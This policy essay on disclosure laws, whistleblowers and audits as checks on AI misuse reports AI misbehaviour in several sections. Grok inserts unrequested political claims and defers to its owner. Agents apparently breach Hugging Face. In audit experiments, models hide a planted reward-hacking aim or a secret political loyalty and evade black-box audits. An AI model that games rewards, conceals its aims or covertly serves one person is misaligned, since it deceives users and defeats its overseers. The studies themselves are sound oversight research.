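A dishonest executive will leave abuse out of the company's reports. Forethought therefore treats whistleblowers as a failsafe when other kinds of transparency fail, and wants them to have secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. A company required to disclose its models' capabilities will find it much harder to hide one if any engineer can safely report it.

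Whistleblowers can deter abuse even if they are rare, because a plotter doesn't know who they are. If each employee who knows about a plot has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10% when five people know and about 64% when 50 know. Protection from retaliation would raise each employee's chance of reporting, but automation reduces the number of people who know.

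An employee can also report only what he sees and understands. Many people may each know a small, innocent-looking part of a plan. Those who see the whole plan may have devised it, or may depend on the company for shares that could make them rich. A report also has to reach someone who will act on it. A warning to a regulator with no authority over internal deployment raises *p* but does not change *q*.

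Forethought proposes that developers configure their AI models to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup, a practice it calls "AI whistleblowing". Automation removes employees who might have witnessed and reported such a plan. The AI systems that replace them could report it instead, since an executive can't easily plan a coup with an AI workforce without telling it something about the plan.

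A model that reported suspected coup plots too readily would send its overseers many false alarms and expose innocent people's private conversations, because novelists, historians and military planners also ask about coups. Someone could also deliberately provoke a false report, perhaps about a rival. An executive with enough control over training could train the model not to report, and a secretly loyal model would never report the person it serves. AI whistleblowing is therefore most useful against people who can use a model but can't alter it, such as an official whose agency buys it from a company.

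### Restaurant grades

The best-known evidence that disclosure works comes from restaurants in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station used hidden cameras to show filthy kitchens. A month later the county decided to make restaurants post a card in the window with a letter grade, from A to C, from their latest hygiene inspection. The rule took effect in January 1998. Inspections had existed for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results. *What Makes Transparency Work?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009), uses these grades as its first example of success.

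Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurants before and after the county introduced hygiene grade cards. They also compared cities in the county that made the cards mandatory at different times. Their data covered every inspection from 1996 to 1998, each restaurant's revenue from confidential tax records, and hospital admissions for all of California. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

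Jin and Leslie used hospital figures showing a fall in illness to show that the kitchens had become cleaner. Higher inspection scores alone could not show this, because inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could ruin a business.

Sixteen years after the study was published, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined its illness figures in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They reproduced the original result with the original five years of data. But when they extended the series to cover 1983 to 2009, they found that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and begun to fall well before the grades were introduced. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California and then receded. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not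 changed their grading, and found almost the same "effect".

Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that illness in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. The second comparison seems more informative because the outbreak was in Southern California. The 20% figure is therefore no longer reliable, though a benefit is still possible because restaurant chains might also have cleaned up their kitchens in neighbouring counties.

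Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which may well be right. Without the fall in illness, however, the better scores are harder to interpret. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) reports that Ho had found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies among inspectors in New York. Customers do seem to have responded to the grades, but it is uncertain whether fewer of them fell ill.

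Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the original study, and officials or commentators cited its doubtful finding on illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. AI has no outcome as easy to measure as hospital admissions. If a developer's scores on a published safety test improve, outsiders will have to find out whether the model became safer or the developer merely learned how to pass the test.

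### Toxic chemicals and mortgages

In 1986, after a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, the US Congress made manufacturers report how many pounds of toxic chemicals each factory released. The resulting Toxics Release Inventory resembles proposals for AI disclosure more than restaurant grades do, because people living near a factory can't switch to another one as diners can.

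Reported releases fell substantially over the next decade. Studies of share prices found that companies with surprisingly high releases lost value when the first figures came out, but investors showed little sign of a lasting reaction. House prices did not seem to respond, and residents put little pressure on polluters. Legislators and environmental regulators used the data most, having wanted stricter rules for years but lacked reliable figures. Fung and colleagues think that companies cut their emissions largely because they feared for their reputations and expected tougher regulation.

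They rate the inventory only moderately effective. Some reductions existed only on paper, because companies had changed how they estimated their releases. Others came from replacing listed chemicals with unlisted ones that might be more toxic. The law measured releases in pounds, without accounting for how toxic the chemicals were or how many people they reached. It therefore remains unclear how much public health benefited.

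Mortgage lending may be the most useful comparison for AI. Since 1975 American banks have had to disclose where they lend, and the law now also covers the race, sex and income of borrowers. Community groups used the figures to accuse particular banks of discrimination. They had leverage because regulators consider a bank's lending record when deciding whether to let it merge with another bank. Researchers found that banks tended to improve their lending to local communities before they applied for a merger. The banks knew that regulators who could block the merger would soon read their figures, which is how disclosure should deter abuse. Minority groups' access to mortgages improved during the 1990s, and Fung and colleagues rate this policy highly effective, although some of its effect must be due to the regulators' power to block mergers.

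All of these cases involve ordinary companies that wanted to stay in business. None of them shows that disclosure can stop a ruler or executive who is trying to escape control by regulators and voters altogether. They are more comparable to milder abuses, such as an AI company secretly favouring its own products or exaggerating its safeguards.

### The case that disclosure fails

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, reject mandated disclosure altogether. In the version published a year later, they blame its failure on the politics that produce disclosure laws, the incentives of the companies that must carry them out, and above all people's limited ability to use the information they receive. They also argue that such laws often harm the people they are supposed to help. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the book that followed, Ben-Shahar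 (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". He compares it to the terms and conditions that everybody accepts without reading.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism fits the case of a company giving a long document to someone who just wants to use its product. Few users of an AI system will read a hundred pages about its behaviour before using it. But the criticism goes too far as a general verdict. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that it overlooks many situations in which mandatory disclosure does seem to work. The mortgage and pollution figures had an effect because a few regulators and campaigners with time, expertise and some power read them. Most proposals to prevent the abuse of AI are aimed at readers like these.

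The political objection is harder to answer. Disclosure laws usually follow a scandal, when the public is paying attention. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (2009), another chapter of *Full Disclosure*, explains why they often weaken afterwards. A few companies bear the cost and have a strong incentive to lobby against the laws, while the benefit is spread over millions of people who have other concerns. The pollution inventory began as a compromise between these interests. It covered a limited number of chemicals and companies, did not require the companies to report their total chemical use, and let them change their estimation methods without notice.

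Financial reporting improved over seven decades despite this problem. Each new accounting scandal brought stricter rules, and pension funds and other large investors kept demanding better figures between scandals. Some companies can also gain from strict rules. Several food manufacturers came to support nutrition labels because they could charge more for healthier products. An AI developer with good safeguards might likewise support a rule that would embarrass a careless rival. But it would have little reason to support one that exposed what its own executives do with unreleased models.

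Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a different criticism in *Seeing without knowing*. They question the assumption that people who can look inside a system will understand it and be able to govern it. Looking inside an algorithm may reveal very little about it, because its effects depend on the people and institutions around it. They want overseers to examine the whole arrangement, including who uses the system and on whom. For an AI that scores people for the police, this would mean asking what officers do with a high score, which nobody could learn from the model's weights.

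Ananny and Crawford also describe what can happen when exposure has no consequences. Companies that trade in personal data have survived years of demands for openness, partly because information is hard to trace once they have sold it. If a corrupt practice continues after it is exposed, people may become more cynical and the corruption may spread. An organisation can also obey a disclosure rule by releasing so many records that nobody finds the important one. AI may help readers search these records, since a model can read a million pages, but they need a model they can trust.

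### Grok's altered instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours because Grok's replies were public. The next day, xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic.

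It was the second such episode in three months. In February, users had found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive had also blamed an employee for that. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to have someone review every change to them, and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

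The first half of the chain worked very well without any disclosure by xAI. Millions of people could see Grok's strange behaviour, and they needed no expertise to tell that something was wrong. Users could complain or leave. xAI responded with more openness, presumably to protect its reputation.

Publishing the prompts did not prevent the next failure. In early July xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line and deleted posts, and anyone could see from the published file what had changed. The company later apologised and blamed an update to other code that supplied instructions to the bot. The published file gave outsiders a starting point for finding the cause, but they still had to rely on xAI to explain it. They also could not confirm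 from the file alone that Grok was running on the published prompt.

That same week, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its system prompt didn't tell it to do so. xAI said the model could identify the company as its maker and had searched for the company's views, and then changed the prompt to stop this. If that is right, nobody planned the behaviour, but it still shows that a model can defer to its owner for reasons that don't appear in its published instructions, so reading them may not reveal a secret loyalty.

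Only the February and May changes look like deliberate attempts to steer what people read, and xAI said that employees acting on their own made both. The July posts may have resulted from carelessness. In each case detection was almost certain and the consequences were modest. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts because they insulted the country's president. But on 14 July, six days after the posts about Hitler, the Pentagon, one of the customers best placed to penalize xAI for its mistakes, announced an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as Anthropic's.

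In November 2025, Grok told users that its owner, Elon Musk, was fitter than the basketball star LeBron James. Musk blamed manipulative questions. Around the turn of the year, users got Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real women and of children, which spread widely on X. This abuse came from users rather than the owner, but in both cases the public found out without a disclosure law. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators elsewhere opened investigations. Within days, xAI restricted the editing of pictures of real people.

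## What the law requires and what companies reveal

People could see what Grok was posting without a disclosure law because it posted in public. But if a company uses an unreleased model to break into a rival's network, there are no users to notice, so outsiders will find out only if an employee tells them or a law makes the company do so. Three American states and the European Union now have laws that might help. Their drafters were thinking mainly of terrorists, accidents and AI that escapes human control, and the laws address those dangers much better than the danger of a person using AI to gain power.

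### Four laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In September 2025 he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which a California State Assembly committee analysis calls a "very light-touch approach". New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the act's original text with language very close to California's.

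Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which had passed its two chambers 52 to 5 and 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework; report on each released model | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data |
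| Given to officials | Risks from internal use; serious incidents | Same as California, plus a filing on ownership | Same as New York | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
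| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The state laws apply to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These large developers must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous, protect unreleased weights from theft, and manage the risks of using models internally. When they release a model, they must publish its intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments. The leading companies were already publishing most of this voluntarily, and the laws let them keep using their existing documents. The main gain is that they can no longer quietly stop, as OpenAI did with its promise to share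 its plans.

The developer writes its own framework, but a state can fine the developer for not following it. That gives a cautious company a reason to promise very little. The developer can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any important change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The European Union's AI Act covers many more developers. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must prepare technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some requirements. In the European Commission's template for the summary, developers list the main datasets and the 10% of scraped internet domains that supplied the most material. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, must also assess "systemic risks" and report serious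 incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A newspaper could use the data summary to find out whether a company had copied its articles. The summary is much less useful for finding a secret loyalty, because training a model to favour its owner might take only a small amount of specially written text, which the company could cover in the summary with a general remark about synthetic data.

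### Would a coup count as a catastrophe?

Much of what the state laws reveal depends on one definition. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

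- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word. A seizure of power is not on the list.

Dr Nathan Reeves, the fictional research director in Forethought's scenario, would probably fall outside the definition, because his robots surround the White House on his orders and so a human is overseeing them. A prosecutor could argue that the robots have evaded the control of their user, the army. That argument is reasonable and might cover many secret loyalties, but the prosecutor would still need more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and there might be neither if the generals gave up without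 a fight. New York and Illinois also define a developer as a private person or a nongovernmental body, so their laws would not cover a government project such as Reeves's Prometheus.

Slower abuses fit even less well. A president who uses AI to find mistakes in every opponent's tax return, or a company whose chatbot gradually turns customers against a proposed law, may do enormous harm without any single incident. The GTG-1002 hacking campaign probably wouldn't qualify either, because people supervised it and few of the intrusions succeeded.

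A narrow definition has some merit because a court can count deaths and dollars, while people will disagree about whether the president with the tax returns is abusing his power or enforcing the law. But a coup is a fairly clear case. A legislature could add "helping someone take or keep public office by illegal means" to the list and drop the casualty threshold for it. Developers would then have to explain in their frameworks how they assess that danger, including the danger from their own executives.

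### Models that stay inside the company

All three state laws cover internal deployment, which is unusual and valuable. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send officials a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. If a company had an unreleased model with exceptional hacking skills, it could hardly leave them out of an honest assessment.

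Developers must publish a report only when they deploy a model, which the laws define as making it available to a third party for use. The summaries on internal use are confidential and exempt from public records requests. They also cover catastrophic risks rather than how a model is used, so a company could accurately describe a model's hacking skills without disclosing that its chief executive had been using it to write attack ads.

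Officials who read something alarming in the summaries may not be able to do much with it. In California the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which has no power under SB 53 to stop a company from using a model. The law lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it doesn't mention passing on the summaries on internal use. In New York the summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can pass them to other government bodies. From 2028 that office must also send an annual report to leaders of both parties in the legislature. Forethought wants legislators from all the major parties to be informed, but the information they receive about incidents will be anonymised and combined into totals.

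The EU's law has a larger gap. One of the recitals, or explanatory notes, at its start says the duties should not apply to a model a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. A model used only to help design its successor could fit that description.

### Users, exceptions and loyalties

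None of the American laws requires a developer to reveal who its users are or what they do with the model. The developer must publish the uses it intends and any "generally applicable" restrictions, a phrase that excludes special terms for a single customer, such as those Anthropic gave the Pentagon.

The state laws do not require a model specification either, so a company can comply without saying whom its model obeys. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs voluntarily, though Anthropic acknowledges that its document does not fully fit some specialised models. In Europe, developers who sign the Code's safety chapter must give the Commission's AI Office the system prompt and specification of any model that poses systemic risks, including how the model should rank conflicting instructions. This is the closest any of these laws comes to Forethought's proposal. European officials could notice if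 a developer had openly told a model to put one person above the law, but finding a secret loyalty would still require testing.

A whistleblower might reveal what the reports leave out. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. If a report accuses an executive, the company doesn't have to share it with that executive. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered the chief executive's private project would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety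 Measures Act* uses the same narrow definition, and New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

The Illinois audits will be more thorough than anything in the other states, since the auditor can read the unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the disclosure law. A company could get a perfect audit even if an executive misused a model in a way the law doesn't cover.

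### Governments exempt themselves

The state laws require companies to disclose the least about their most powerful customers. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", wording similar to the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses". If a company agreed to the lawful mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to allow, it would not have to report this under SB 53, RAISE or SB 315.

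California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a confidentiality clause in a Pentagon contract could override a duty to disclose. Developers may also redact information where necessary to protect national security, trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe the kind of information they removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

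The EU's AI Act has an even broader exemption. It does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells one version of a model to an army and another to the public still has duties for the civilian version. But the Act does not help Europeans find out how their own intelligence services use AI.

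These exemptions have respectable reasons. It is not a state legislature's role to supervise the US armed forces, EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and a detailed public account of military AI would help enemies. These reasons don't rule out restricted disclosure to elected representatives with security clearances.

### Fines and enforcement

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine for a single violation, in about eight minutes. Fines for several violations can add up, and a lawsuit would embarrass a company that sells itself as safe. But a fine that the company pays will hardly deter an executive who hopes to gain billions of dollars or control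 of a country.

The European fines are more in proportion to a company's size because their limit depends on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could have reached 3% of that, or about $138 million. The limit will be several times higher in 2027.

Only state attorneys general can sue for these penalties in America, so people who think a company has hidden something have to persuade an elected official to act. New York's attorney general cannot sue yet, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, the registration and whistleblower rules start on the same day, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). California must publish its first annual figures on serious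 incidents and whistleblower reports by or soon after 1 January 2027. These figures should give the first official indication of whether anyone is using the state's law.

Congress could replace the states' rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and all three states have provisions for accepting equivalent federal rules on incident reports. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The Congress elected in November 2026 first meets in January 2027, and any bill that the current Congress has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Until Congress passes a law, the states' rules are likely to work as a national standard, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues, because the big developers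 operate in all three states and are unlikely to write a separate framework for each.

### What Anthropic had to tell investors

A much older law required Anthropic to disclose more. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first disclose its finances, ownership and the risks it faces. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its disclosure document, called an S-1, in June 2026. It published the S-1 on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)).

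The S-1 is most useful here for showing who controls Anthropic. The company's seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the document, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' support. Anyone who worries that an AI company's leaders might misuse its models can now see whom to watch at Anthropic, and that public shareholders could not remove them.

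The filing also shows who has leverage over Anthropic. The company has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that it has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business, which makes Grok. Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers with their own AI models might favour them over Anthropic's. It also listed the government as a risk. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article based on Politico's reporting, lists investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that could affect employees.

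Anthropic's S-1 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX used 38 pages for its own, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist shutdown, and that insiders might misuse their access to its systems. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also admitted that how well it verifies its customers depends on how they get access to its models. This limits its transparency, because it can't tell others who a customer is if it isn't sure itself.

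The 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing can leave a reader unsure which ones the company takes seriously. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The blogger thezvi has the opposite complaint, that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and both may be right.

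People who bought shares can sue for their losses if the company's S-1 contains a materially false statement, but people harmed by an AI company's false safety report can't sue under the state AI laws, because only the attorney general can enforce the reporting duties. Securities law, however, deals with what might cost shareholders money, so it offers little protection against an abuse that stays hidden and raises profits while harming other people.

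Going public relieves Anthropic of one disclosure duty. New York and Illinois will require a private developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but a listed developer to name only those who own 50% or more. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion in Anthropic, which is worth between $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion at its offer price, so both probably own more than 5% and both own far less than 50%. In practice the public loses little information, because federal rules already require large shareholders of listed companies to identify themselves.

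### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, a group of academic researchers has measured how much AI companies tell the public, whether or not a law requires it. They define 100 indicators, each with notes on what a company must reveal, and award one point for each indicator the company satisfies. A company earns one point for naming its five main sources of licensed data, and others for disclosing how much computing power and energy it used. The researchers then send each company its score so that it can object or publish more.

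*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies. The average was 40.69 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, two smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses, came next. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. Mistral was near the bottom, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14 each.

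| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Collected what was already public |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Asked companies for reports, then published them |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Used reports from some companies and collected the rest themselves |

The averages rose and then fell sharply, but they don't measure the same thing. In 2024 the researchers asked companies for information directly, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This was a real gain in disclosure, though it depended on the researchers' request. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and added new ones on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use, so a company that published exactly the same information as the year before could have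 lost points.

The group of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time in 2025, all with low scores. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly 8 of the 17 points lost since 2024. Several returning companies also scored lower. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between 2 and 6.

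Some of that decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the best performers, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues found other companies that had also stopped disclosing some information. Most of the companies they had scored before did worse, but nobody can say how much worse they would have done on the old indicators.

Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use the models and how the models affect the economy. They said much more about their tests of what models can do and how dangerous they are, but often too little for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model that has already seen the answers can score well on a published safety test without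 being safe.

The laws will help with only part of this. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and a separate California law has required them to post documentation about it since January 2026. European regulators can ask for figures on computing power. But none of the laws in the table requires developers to tell the public how people use their models, the information that would most help someone looking for abuse. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure in many of these areas.

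Contrary to a common assumption, a company can release a model's weights and still disclose little about the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of the models assessed in the ranking, but they averaged 30 points. IBM and AI21 Labs also released weights and averaged 81.

Business customers may explain some of the differences in scores. The three top companies sell mainly to other businesses, and a bank buying an AI system can insist on knowing where the data came from, which a user of a free chatbot has no bargaining power to do. The large American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that they want to avoid a bad ranking but see little benefit in a very good one. Companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures which companies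 cooperated.

The index doesn't show whether companies that disclose more commit fewer abuses. IBM, which scored 95, has had nothing like the alteration of Grok's instructions at xAI, which scored 14. But that could be simply because IBM doesn't run a chatbot on a social network owned by a politically active billionaire. The index also concerns each company's flagship model, so a company could score 95 while its executives misused an unreleased one.

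A larger study would be hard to interpret, because secretive companies are also better at hiding abuse. The public knows about the GTG-1002 hacking campaign because Anthropic published an account of it. A company that had noticed the same attack and kept quiet would have had fewer known abuses on its record.

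## How outsiders can check what is disclosed

A company can mislead outsiders about its AI even if everything it publishes is true. If it runs a hundred safety tests and publishes only the ninety that went well, readers may think the AI is safer than the full results suggest. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They want independent auditors to examine what the public can't see and publish conclusions the public can rely on, as accountants do with a company's books.

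Honest companies leave things out too, because they can't disclose what they haven't noticed. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI found out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) dates OpenAI's public disclosure to 21 July.

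### What each kind of access reveals

Anyone can question a released model, which is enough to catch conspicuous behaviour such as Grok's and to compare the model's answers with its published specification. But a tester sees only the answers to the questions she asks. Alex Mallen, of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure test results mean much outside the settings tested. A tester also can't tell whether the government or the company's executives use a different version.

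An auditor who has the weights can run the model on her own computers, without the company's filters or monitoring. She can also study what happens inside the model as it answers. One tool for this, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks the model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. If a feature for the company's chief executive became active whenever the model answered questions about tax law, she would want to know why. She couldn't learn from the weights alone who had caused this or whether it was deliberate.

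The training data and code might show whether a model was built to serve a particular person, since whoever wants that usually has to train the model to do it, and the examples are in the data. Ten thousand invented conversations in which an assistant takes the owner's side are much better evidence of intent than a few odd answers from the model. But the auditor has to rely on the company to hand over all the data.

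An auditor who works inside the company can read internal records, interview staff and ask about models the public has never heard of. Only an auditor with this access can catch an executive who uses a sound model to plan something illegal, because the plan leaves no trace in the weights or the training data.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor must take on trust. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. AAL-2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, gives auditors more of the company's secret information and has them examine the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. An audit in 2026 can therefore catch carelessness but might miss deliberate deception.

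### An experiment with a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much auditors' access matters. They gave a model a secret aim and had four teams look for it.

AI companies often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second AI that scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers invented 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a chatbot on made-up documents that described these quirks, and then trained it to exploit most of them. It began to exploit the others too, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, even when that made its answers worse for the user. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

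The four teams had three days to find something worrying in the model, without knowing what it was. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data, which contained the made-up documents about reward models.

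This suggests that training data helps auditors a lot, but the experiment can't show how much, because every team that had the data also had the weights. Only one team had neither, so its failure may partly reflect bad luck or less skill. The hidden aim was also fairly easy to notice once someone knew where to look, since it affected ordinary answers about things like recipes. An AI that serves one politician might be harder to catch, because it might behave normally in almost every conversation.

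### Audits for secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested that harder case. They trained small research models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to favour one politician in certain conversations and otherwise behave like ordinary assistants. They then tried five auditing techniques that require only the ability to use the model, including asking it whether it was loyal to anyone.

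| What the auditor had | How often the audit exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Use of the model, without knowing whom it served | 0% of attempts, with every technique |
| Use of the model, and the politician's name | 0–17% of attempts, depending on technique and model |

An automated auditor, an AI that holds whole conversations with the model, also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones when it didn't know the politician's name.

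A success rate of 17% can still be useful, because an auditor doesn't need every attempt to succeed. If a technique works in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 30 attempts give a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of at least one success. The five techniques never raised a false alarm about the ordinary models, so even one success would be a strong warning. An auditor could list likely beneficiaries, such as the company's owner, its chief executive and the head of government, and test for each. However, the list may not include the right name, and some techniques found nothing in 30 attempts even when given it.

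Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate samples of the data for anything worrying, and it picked out planted examples even when they were a small part of the data, though its precision varied. Nobody knows how well these results carry over to frontier models, which are far larger and learn from far more data. Both experiments still suggest that auditors should ask for training data, which Wan and colleagues found is among the things companies are most secretive about.

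### Showing that a model has not changed

Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. If an auditor approves the model that an army wants to put in its robots, there must also be a way to check a year later that the robots still run the same model.

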